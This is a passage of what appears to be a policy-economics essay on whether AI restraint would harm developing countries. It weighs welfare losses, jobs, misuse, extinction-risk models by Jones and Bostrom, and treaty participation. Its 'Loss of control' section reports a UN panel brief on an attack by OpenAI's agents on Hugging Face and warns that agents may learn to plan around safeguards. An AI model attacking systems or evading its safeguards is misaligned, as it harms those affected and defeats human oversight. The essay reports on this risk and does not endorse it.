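The formula multiplies the dollars lost by the value of each dollar. A person who loses a share x of income c loses x × c dollars. The standard assumption is that a dollar is worth c^(−η) to someone with income c. The product is x × c^(1 − η), which is accurate as long as the loss is small, because a large loss would make each remaining dollar more valuable.

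At η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone and the formula gives the loss in money. At η = 1, income cancels out and only the share matters, so the richer person loses twice as much. At η = 2, the loss is x divided by c, which is 0.04 ÷ 80,000, or 0.0000005, for the richer person and 0.02 ÷ 2,000, or 0.00001, for the poorer one. The poorer person loses 20 times as much.

Economists mostly use values of η between 1 and 2. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government used 1, and the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending uses 1.3 to weight gains to people on different incomes. Economists estimate η from how people save, how much they will pay to avoid risk, and how steeply governments tax the rich. These methods produce different estimates, and some of the disagreement is ethical, because choosing a higher η also means caring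 more about inequality.

The next table adds a case in which the poorer person forgoes only 0.8 per cent, one-fifth of the percentage the richer person forgoes. Sub-Saharan Africa's productivity gains are roughly the same fraction of Europe's under current conditions.

| η | Value of a dollar to the poorer person, compared with the richer | Losses of 4% and 2% | Losses of 4% and 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
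| 0 | The same | Richer loses 80 times more | Richer loses 200 times more |
| 1 | 40 times as much | Richer loses twice as much | Richer loses 5 times as much |
| 1.3 | About 120 times as much | Poorer loses 1.5 times as much | Richer loses 1.7 times as much |
| 1.5 | About 250 times as much | Poorer loses 3.2 times as much | Poorer loses 1.3 times as much |
| 2 | 1,600 times as much | Poorer loses 20 times as much | Poorer loses 8 times as much |

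With losses of 4 and 2 per cent, the two people lose the same amount of welfare at an η of about 1.19. With losses of 4 and 0.8 per cent, they do so at about 1.44. Both values are well within the range that economists use. Whether restraint would hurt poor people most therefore depends on the value of η, which reasonable economists dispute, and on whether Africa gets reliable electricity. The claim that it would is strongest in the high-adoption scenario, because poorer people would then lose the larger share of income, and so more welfare at any η of 1 or more.

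### Losses that later growth cannot restore

The welfare formula lets later gains offset earlier losses, which is reasonable for income but not for deaths. A shopkeeper who earns $40 a year less for two years, and then $100 a year more because AI spread faster afterwards, gains overall. But better tools in the third year cannot bring back a child who died in the first because a clinic missed an infection. It is uncertain how many deaths a delay would cause, since no trial has yet shown that AI advice in a poor country's clinics reduces deaths.

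Putting a money value on deaths can also hide where they occur. Governments often value a small reduction in the risk of death by what people would pay for it, and richer people can pay more. If that value rises in proportion to income, one death among people who earn $80,000 counts for as much as 40 deaths among people who earn $2,000. Weighting each dollar with η = 1 exactly cancels the difference, because a dollar then counts 40 times as much for the poorer group. A count of deaths avoids the problem, so a negotiator comparing losses under a treaty should report that count separately from the monetary losses.

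That count could still be higher in rich countries, whose patients would probably be the first to get drugs discovered with AI. Poor countries would lose more from delays to tools that make up for missing staff or help deliver existing treatments.

The loss from delay is partly irreversible in schooling too. Suppose a country plans to give AI tutoring to every pupil in the first year of senior secondary school, and restraint delays the programme by two years. Two year groups will pass through that grade without it. A faster roll-out afterwards would help younger pupils, but those two groups would need separate classes to catch up, and many of them would already have left school. They will have lost little if the benefit of tutoring fades within months, as it may, but they could earn less for decades if it would have lasted through their working lives.

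### When the alternative is no doctor

The benefit of an AI tool depends on what people would use without it. The World Bank considers AI especially valuable in countries with few trained professionals. Without an AI diagnosis, a patient in a rich country would usually see a doctor, while one in a poor country might see a health worker with little training, or nobody.

Suppose an AI tool raises the share of cases of a dangerous illness that doctors recognise from 90 to 92 per cent, and the share that health workers recognise from 40 to 70 per cent. Delaying the tool by a year would mean two more missed cases per hundred patients with the illness in a rich country, where doctors are plentiful, and 30 more in a poor country, where health workers provide the care. The loss per patient would be 15 times as large in the poor country, even though health workers with the tool would still miss more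 cases than doctors without it.

The income forecasts mostly omit this difference. They measure savings on tasks that people are already paid to do, so they include the gain when a radiologist reads scans faster. A village that gets its first competent reading of a scan saves no labour, because nobody was doing the work before. GDP would reflect that benefit only later and in part, for instance if the patient recovered and went back to work.

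The argument depends on how well the tool can stand in for the missing professional. In Kano, language-model advice did little to bring health workers' plans closer to what a doctor on the spot would do. The tutoring in Benin City took place with teachers in the room. Schindler and colleagues describe AI as adding to scarce staff in both fields, and expect it to work only where people adapt it to local constraints and supervise it. A country with hardly any clinicians or teachers may therefore have the most to gain from a good substitute, but it may also be the least able to use AI as an assistant because it has so few people to adapt and supervise it.

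### Whether the gains would reach the poorest

The comparison so far has used one average person per country, which can mislead badly if AI's gains go to a few people. *From predictions to practice*, a March 2026 World Bank article, finds that technology professionals adopt generative AI first and other occupations follow slowly. This process has barely begun in low-income countries.

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF working paper, uses data on worldwide use of Anthropic's models to calculate an index of how concentrated the value of that use is among occupations. In developing economies the index is close to its maximum of 1, meaning nearly all the value comes from use by a small group of professionals. High-income countries average between 0.4 and 0.5. Concentration is falling in many countries.

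The welfare loss from a delay depends heavily on who within a poor country loses the income. At η = 2, if ten people on $2,000 each lose $40, the welfare loss is 100 times what it would be if one professional on $20,000 lost the full $400. A delay that mainly affects programmers and consultants in Lagos would still be a loss to Nigeria, but it would give little support to the claim that restraint hurts the world's poorest people.

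Data on who uses AI aren't enough to compare what rich and poor countries lose from a delay, because people can benefit from AI without using it themselves. A patient benefits if a nurse gets better advice from it, and a farmer benefits from a text message that someone else's model produced. The data also cover only one company's models, so they leave out much of the prediction software used in weather forecasting and X-ray screening. The poorest people may benefit mostly through public services like these. If so, their gains depend more on whether governments and charities pay for the services than on chatbots.

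Cheaper interventions that already exist could also make up for some of the benefits lost to a delay. Vaccines, bed nets and better teaching materials do not depend on frontier AI, and many poor communities still lack them. Schindler and colleagues cite randomised trials in five African countries in which digital advice raised crop yields by up to 15 per cent on its own and by 20 to 30 per cent when farmers also received complementary inputs. Getting seed and fertiliser to farmers during a pause might therefore recover a good part of the harvest that better AI advice would have brought.

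Rich countries have fewer such options, because nearly all their children already have vaccines and textbooks. So a delayed AI tool is, in principle, easier to replace in a poor country, which partly offsets the argument from scarce doctors. But a substitute reduces the forgone benefit only if somebody provides it during the delay, and money not spent on AI doesn't automatically go to bed nets. A cheap intervention that has gone unfunded for twenty years does little for someone who would have used the AI.

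## The harms that restraint would spare developing countries

Restraint would hold back the harms of new AI as well as its benefits, and the harms can arrive sooner. A better model helps a farmer only after somebody has adapted it, paid for it and delivered it, which may take years. A fraudster abroad can use the same model against that farmer the week it is released. Frontier AI may therefore harm a country with a long diffusion lag well before helping it. A pause could spare such a country some harms immediately, with little loss of benefits until later.

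### Jobs

The World Bank estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. By these estimates, restraint would protect about three times as large a share of jobs in rich countries as in developing ones. The Bank concludes that developing economies have more to gain from AI and less to fear than richer nations, according to Daily Sabah. The Bank is less confident about the long run, when AI could eliminate many of the middle-class jobs that let people move up.

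The Bank's 4.5 per cent estimates exposure, not jobs lost. There is little evidence yet on actual job losses, and it comes from rich countries. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's panel of 40 experts, cites a fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent, relative to other workers, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. It also notes that economic studies of AI favour advanced economies, large firms and formal work, so they provide little evidence about informal workers such as street traders in Accra.

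A national average can also hide a vulnerable export industry. India and the Philippines employ many people in call centres, back offices and software firms that serve foreign clients. Their jobs depend on how fast those clients adopt AI, which may be much faster than India or the Philippines does. A pause could therefore protect these workers almost immediately.

The pause would protect programmers better than customer service workers. Most proposals leave today's models in use, and companies can already use those to answer routine customer questions. The next generation of AI agents is a greater threat to programmers. One study that the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks these systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If a pause stopped that growth, programmers would have more time to retrain, and students could choose a different degree.

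The losses would also fall on fewer people than the gains. If AI raises the incomes of 50 people by $40 a year each, and one worker moves from a job paying $5,000 a year to one paying $3,000, total income does not change. A government could tax the 50 to compensate the one, but many poor countries have no unemployment insurance to distribute the money.

### Whether a slowdown would close the gap

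In its report, the World Bank warns that AI "could widen gaps between countries", as quoted by Daily Sabah. The UN panel also worries that, while AI may narrow differences in skill between people doing the same task, it may widen the gaps between firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour. In 2025, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13.

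The income gap between rich and poor countries can widen without making anyone poorer. The IMF forecasts that AI will raise GDP in both the United States and low-income countries, but by twice the percentage in the United States. Restraint that cancelled both gains would narrow the gap but leave everyone worse off. An argument for restraint based on the widening gap therefore has to show that AI would leave poor countries worse off in absolute terms.

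According to the panel, dominant suppliers can charge far more than their costs, and governments that rely on taxing wages may lose revenue if income moves to the owners of AI abroad. If a Kenyan insurer replaces ten clerks with a subscription to an American model, Kenya loses the tax on ten salaries, and much of the subscription fee leaves the country. The insurer's profits may rise, but Kenya as a whole could still be worse off. The supplier also gains leverage, because it could withdraw the service.

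A pause would only temporarily narrow the gap in AI use. In the earlier example, a country is six years behind the frontier when a three-year pause begins. The gap falls from six levels to three by year 3, stays there until year 6 and returns to six by year 9. If the country used the pause to cut its adoption lag to four years, the gap would settle at four levels.

A cap on training would not narrow the gap in who builds AI, even temporarily. American and Chinese companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, while a newcomer such as Sarvam AI could not legally train a competing one. The cap would preserve the concentration that worries the panel, whereas slowing only the leading companies could reduce it.

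### Attacks and misuse

The case for restraint is stronger on security. The panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to prevent attacks and recover from them. Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Their safeguards may not recognise local crimes, and the panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which an American safety team might never have thought to test for.

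The panel also expects that advanced models may help novices misuse biotechnology. An engineered disease could spread to countries whether or not they use AI, and would probably kill more people where doctors are scarce, as in sub-Saharan Africa.

Restraint could not undo the misuse that existing models allow. According to the panel, developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of an open-weight model once they have published it, because others can retrain it for malicious purposes. A ban on new open weights would deny better models to criminals, but also to health services. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence that a pause could also prolong the period in which people face attacks that use today's AI without the better defences that later AI might provide.

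Still, slower defenders gain more from extra time. A bank or ministry that replaces its software every two years can't fix a weakness before the next generation of attack tools if those tools arrive in six months, but it may be able to if a pause delays them. Poor countries probably have more of these institutions, so a pause would help them more, provided they used it to improve their defences.

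### Loss of control

In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as the inability of people to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the summer's attack, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

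The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable either. Some panel members object to more dramatic language. At the brief's launch, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or it hardly matters. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts disagree about. Catastrophe belongs to the second category, though small failures are known to be possible.

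If one did happen, it would reach countries that had no say in the decision to build the system. The panel finds that a local failure could spread across borders and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Its July report cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Low-income and developing countries have 6.8 billion people, or 83 per cent of humanity, according to Daily Sabah. Without China's 1.4 billion, they have 5.4 billion. If AI killed everyone, about two-thirds of the dead would be from these remaining countries, which don't build frontier models. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 5.4 million lives there in expectation. No measured benefit of AI in developing countries is nearly that large. But nobody has measured the risk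 of extinction, or how much any particular restraint would lower it.

Delay alone might not lower the risk at all. If researchers learned nothing during a two-year pause, people would gain two years of life but then face the same risk. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which is a reason to slow down. But in September the panel added that speed is not the only problem, because today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. A pause would therefore have to produce new kinds of safeguard.

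### Jones's model of growth and survival

Poorer people can rationally accept more danger in exchange for growth, which is one economic reason their government might not demand restraint, even though they had no part in creating this risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modeled that choice in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

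In the model, society chooses how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive immediately and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

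The choice depends on v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts the value of a year of life into dollars. Jones puts that value at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

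Each additional year of using AI exposes each person to a chance δ of losing something worth v, and brings extra consumption of g. Society should therefore keep using the AI until v equals g ÷ δ. Jones assumes that g is 10 per cent, which is very generous given that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g ÷ δ is 10, which exceeds the American v of 6, so Americans should start using the AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, g ÷ δ is 5 and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate how the choice works.

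As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing, while an extra year of life still includes everything they already enjoy. They would therefore give up a larger share of their income for another year. How quickly v rises depends on η (Jones's γ), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and which also determined the welfare loss from a delay. If c is consumption as a multiple of the American average, v is 6 + ln(c) when η is 1 and 7c − 1 when η is 2.

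At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, v has to rise from 6 to 10 before society stops. Two commonly used values of η lead to very different recommendations about when that should be. With η at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With η at 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

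In a second version, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk that Jones finds worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| η | Consumption grows 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
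| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because wellbeing has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify far more risk because, like extinction, they are measured in years of life, which don't lose value the way extra dollars do. But this supports risky AI only where nothing safer, such as a vaccine, would prevent the deaths.

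### Applying the model to a poor country

Jones says that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. He gives no figures for them, but we can calculate some from his formula. If η is 1, someone who consumes $2,000 a year, a twentieth of the American average, has a v of about 3, half the American figure. This person should use the AI that carries a 2 per cent yearly risk for about 20 years, accepting a total risk of 33 per cent, whereas an average American should refuse it outright.

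A poor person has a stronger reason than a rich person to take risks for extra income because the income would improve their life more, not because their life is worth less.

The result reverses if less of the growth reaches poor countries, because poor people's greater need for growth is a reason to accept danger only if they get enough of it. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year in the United States but by 5 per cent in the poor country, the same two-to-one ratio as in the IMF's forecast. For the poorer person, g ÷ δ falls to 2.5, which is below 3, so now neither person should accept the AI.

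With η at 2, the model gives implausible results for very poor people. At $2,000 a year, v is −0.65, which would mean that such a life is worse than death. Jones notes that v arguably should not fall below 1, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. But the formula puts it below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. So the model can show that poorer people would tend to accept more risk, but it can't reliably estimate how much more the poorest would accept.

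Jones also leaves out investment in safety, which might make it better to wait until the risk has fallen. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024) extended the model to include a pause. After finding a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some assumptions do make a pause worthwhile. This matters for poor countries too, because a person who would accept a 33 per cent risk would still prefer a short wait for a smaller one.

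### Bostrom on short lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing life expectancies. He counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

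That number depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent for someone with 40 years left to live, and 44 per cent for someone with 25 years left, because that person has less to lose.

When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, even when the risk is already below 97 per cent. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety by studying the actual system. By this reasoning, a cap lasting decades would be much too long unless the starting risk was very high and safety research was slow.

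He expects people to disagree about timing according to their circumstances. Other things equal, those who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. If policymakers also give extra weight to the worst-off, as prioritarian ethics recommends, the best launch date for the world is earlier.

Bostrom rejects the idea that people in poor countries can more easily wait for AI's benefits because they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap narrows considerably when he compares the average number of years people have left, but people in rich countries still have more.

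His argument depends even more than Jones's on who gets the benefits. He acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads the technology might gain more than others, but does not examine this in his paper. Suppose a person with 40 years left has only a 1 in 100 chance of receiving the life-extending treatment. Their expected remaining life after a successful launch is then about 54 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 25 per cent. If they have no chance of receiving the treatment and gain nothing else, no risk is acceptable.

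### Consent, future generations and the poorest citizens

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A patient can normally refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls it abhorrent to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, observes that Amodei's decisions affect whether he will live to 65. People in Malawi are in the same position and have even less influence over Anthropic. A pause would also be imposed without consent on some people, such as a dying woman who would gladly take the gamble. But imposing an extinction risk is more severe, because governments can lift a pause and nobody can reverse extinction.

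Both arguments also change if future people count. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, he adds that he would not endorse its focus on existing people as the correct view all things considered. Extinction would prevent all later births, and most children born this century will probably be born in today's developing countries.

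When Jones gives the future more weight, with η at 2, the extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, however, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because many future generations would live longer. Concern for the future therefore favours caution only if AI's main benefit is income. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

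A government may also choose differently from its poorest citizens. Ministers usually have higher incomes than the people they govern, so in Jones's model they should be more cautious about extinction. But ministers also take into account data-centre investment and national growth, while a landless labourer may get almost nothing from either. If AI raises national income by 5 per cent a year but leaves the labourer's income unchanged, the government might accept a small risk that the labourer has good reason to refuse.

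On the other hand, a mother whose child has an untreatable disease might accept far more danger than her health minister would. Neither model can predict what she would choose. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences may not match their narrow self-interest, because they hold different beliefs about the risk and care about their children and grandchildren. A government would need to ask its poor citizens before claiming to accept the risk on their behalf.

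## Whether the cost decides who joins a restrictive agreement

Whether a government should sign an agreement on AI restraint is a narrower question than whether restraint is good for its people. If the United States and China cap training, a clinic in Zambia will wait longer for a better model whether or not Zambia has signed, so Zambia's government is deciding only whether to take on the duties and benefits of membership.

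Even a very large or very small loss from restraint therefore does not determine whether a country has good reason to join or refuse.

### The participation condition

Suppose the leading states' cap costs a country F in forgone benefits and lowers its risk by an amount worth R. If the country stays out, it ends up with R − F. If it joins, it gets R − F too, but three more amounts come in. Its own membership may remove some further risk, worth r to the country itself. Members may receive something that outsiders don't, worth S, such as money or access to models. And membership has its own cost, C. The country does better by joining if

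R − F + r + S − C > R − F

R and F appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

r + S > C

Suppose a country expects to lose $500 million from the cap whether or not it joins the agreement. Joining would cost it $3 million in inspections and paperwork, but would also reduce its own risk, a benefit worth $1 million, and bring $5 million worth of training for its engineers. It would gain $3 million by joining, and would gain the same amount if the cap cost it $5 billion.

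Apart from administrative work, a country gives something up by joining only if the agreement limits what it could otherwise do, such as train large models, host data centres, buy chips freely or keep those options for later. A country can also lose something by staying out. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, so one benefit of membership is continued access.

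A country's forgone benefits matter again if its decision determines whether the agreement exists. For example, a cap would be hard to enforce without help from the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A government can also argue and vote against a treaty before anyone adopts it. So a poor country that expects to lose more than it gains could reasonably oppose a cap at the United Nations, then join once the leading states had adopted it anyway.

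### Four kinds of country

For a country with no plans to build frontier models, C is small. So is r, because the country's promise not to train dangerous models removes almost no danger. A modest benefit for members would make joining worthwhile.

Fewer countries are in this position than one might think. Reaching the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations would take a single H100 chip about 700,000 hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, before salaries and failed attempts. Many poor governments could afford that for a model in their own languages.

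A country with no such plans today might still want the right later. Suppose a government sees a 2 per cent chance that in 15 years it will want to train a model the treaty forbids, and that training the model would then be worth $1 billion. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the right is worth about $13 million today.

India already plans to train large models. The 4,000 chips that its government lent to Sarvam AI could reach the draft treaty's limit on training compute in about a week, so joining would forbid training runs that Indian engineers can do now. Because Indian models trail the frontier, stopping them would remove little risk in the near term. India would need a large benefit in return for joining. Access to chips might be one, since the right to train large models is worth much less without them.

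The level of the threshold matters more to India's decision than the worldwide cost of restraint does. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the same chips would need about two years to reach it, and India would give up little by joining. Other countries have similar ambitions. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" could pool their computing power to build frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

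Under a cap on training, a data-centre host such as the United Arab Emirates could still earn money from running existing models, but it would lose contracts for large training runs. Those contracts become more valuable as other countries join, because companies that still want to train have fewer places to go. Joining therefore costs the host most when almost everyone else has signed.

The host's decision also matters most to the world at that point, but the host gets only a small part of the benefit. If its signature cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, only about 11,000 of the 8.2 million lives saved in expectation would be in the Emirates. That could still justify giving up a lot of revenue, but only if the host's government believed the estimate. The United States could also make staying out expensive by refusing to license chips.

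A leading state can't treat the cost of the regime as fixed, because that cost depends largely on whether it joins. If the United States refuses, American companies keep training and the country avoids most of its forgone benefit. It must therefore weigh the whole of F in its decision, and the IMF forecasts that it stands to gain more from AI than any other region. The United States would also remove far more risk by joining than India or the Emirates would. But if Chinese companies carried on, an American cap would remove less danger and might give China the lead. China faces the same problem if American companies carry on. The claim that the cost of restraint will keep countries out therefore applies mainly to the two leading states, and only partly to others.

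### Free riding

A country free-rides when it benefits from the safety that other countries' restraint provides without restraining itself. The economist Scott Barrett studied how free-riding affects treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because no world government can force states to keep their promises, he looked for agreements where no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

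A simple version of the problem has 100 identical countries. Restraint costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. In an agreement with k members, each member gets k − c and each outsider gets k. Members will restrain themselves only if k is at least c, since otherwise they would do better with no agreement.

Suppose c is 3.5 and ten countries have joined. One of them could leave, save 3.5 and lose only 1, because the other nine would still find restraint worthwhile. Others would leave for the same reason until four were left. If one of those four left, the remaining three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and would abandon restraint too, so all four stay. The table repeats the calculation for higher costs.

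| Cost of restraint to each member (c) | Members of the stable agreement | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each country if all 100 restrained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 96.5 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 51 | 49.5 |
| 94.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 95 | 5.5 |

Many countries join only when cooperation achieves little. When it could achieve a great deal, as in the first row, almost every country waits for others to act. Barrett reached the same conclusion with more realistic costs and benefits.

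Two states build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between them might achieve most of the restraint on its own. If Moldova benefited from the resulting safety without signing, no other country would be worse off, because Moldova would not have trained a frontier model even without the agreement.

But the benefits of restraint may not add up country by country, as they do in the model. If a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, one capable outsider might cancel much of what the members had achieved. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett discusses such "weakest link" problems, where success depends on the country that does the least. To eradicate smallpox, for instance, health workers had to stop it everywhere. Countries have a stronger reason to cooperate on these problems, because one that breaks the agreement also endangers itself. But that reason persuades only governments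 that believe in the danger, and many are unsure whether AI poses one.

### Relocation

Countries outside the agreement therefore matter most as places where companies could move their training. If a cap stops 20 dangerous training runs in the member states but five of them move abroad, it prevents at most three-quarters of the danger it was meant to prevent, and less if nobody inspects the runs that moved.

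A company that wanted to move would need chips, electricity, engineers and copies of its code. The engineers might not be hard to find. According to *Blueprint for multinational AI development*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many would move, since it includes researchers from other countries who have settled in the United States. Chips are harder to get, because few companies make the advanced ones and governments already control their export.

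Negotiators therefore need signatures only from the leading states, the countries that supply the chip industry, and any country with enough electricity and chips to host a large training run, not from all 193 UN members. Some of those hosts may be developing countries, such as India or Malaysia. The reasons to seek signatures from most other developing countries are the agreement's legitimacy and what those countries may be able to build in twenty years.

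### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

No government has yet had to decide whether to join an AI cap. The nearest thing to a test is a statement that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes three requests:

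- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

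Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to A News.

The Call is not binding and does not propose a cap or a pause. As Hindustan Times points out, it leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate, and crossing one would lead to a meeting, not a ban. A government that signed it therefore gave up very little, although one that expected the new institution to impose limits later might have counted those limits as a future loss.

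The text also includes a call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Developing countries could cite that line in later talks, but it doesn't commit anyone to provide models, chips or money.

At launch the Call had 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. Five of the countries were developing ones (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye). The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. About a quarter of the world's high-income countries had signed, compared with roughly one in 25 developing countries. India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil had not signed, nor had the United States or China.

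The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine other countries, which it does not name, signed the Call shortly after its launch, and that the United States and China had still not signed in late October. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. Members would give up even less under that scheme than under the Call's other proposals.

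### Two votes at the General Assembly

Recorded votes cover more countries than the Call, but they are even weaker evidence about restraint. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two, with two abstentions, to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 members did not vote.

In the UN vote on the panel, the United States and Paraguay voted no. The American delegate said her country objected "with sovereignty in mind", and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic competition. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China, asked for frameworks that would include developing countries fairly. AP (2026) reports that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the panel had a Russian member.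 None of these positions concerned forgone benefits, which is unsurprising because the panel writes reports and doesn't take any benefits away.

The agreement had broken down by November. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft supports the same scientific panel and the Global Dialogue held in Geneva, RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, presented it as a defence of countries that want a digital future that isn't dictated by a few states and corporations, according to Aleshin's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН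 принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026).

European governments had backed the panel in February, so they can't have been objecting to the idea of a UN panel in November. They may have disliked the draft's wording, its sponsor or both. Neither vote imposed a limit on AI, yet the Assembly went from near-unanimity to a split. Politics between blocs can evidently divide it over AI even when no country is being asked to give up any of AI's benefits.

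### What China and the United States offer

China and the United States are both courting countries that don't build frontier models. China has set up the cooperation organisation that Pakistan helped to found. In October it also published the Xiong'an Vision, which supports UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation for developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

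The American offer is mainly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate in February's debate, promised support for "like-minded nations working together to encourage the development of AI", but ruled out ceding authority over AI to international bodies. In September Trump told the Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report.

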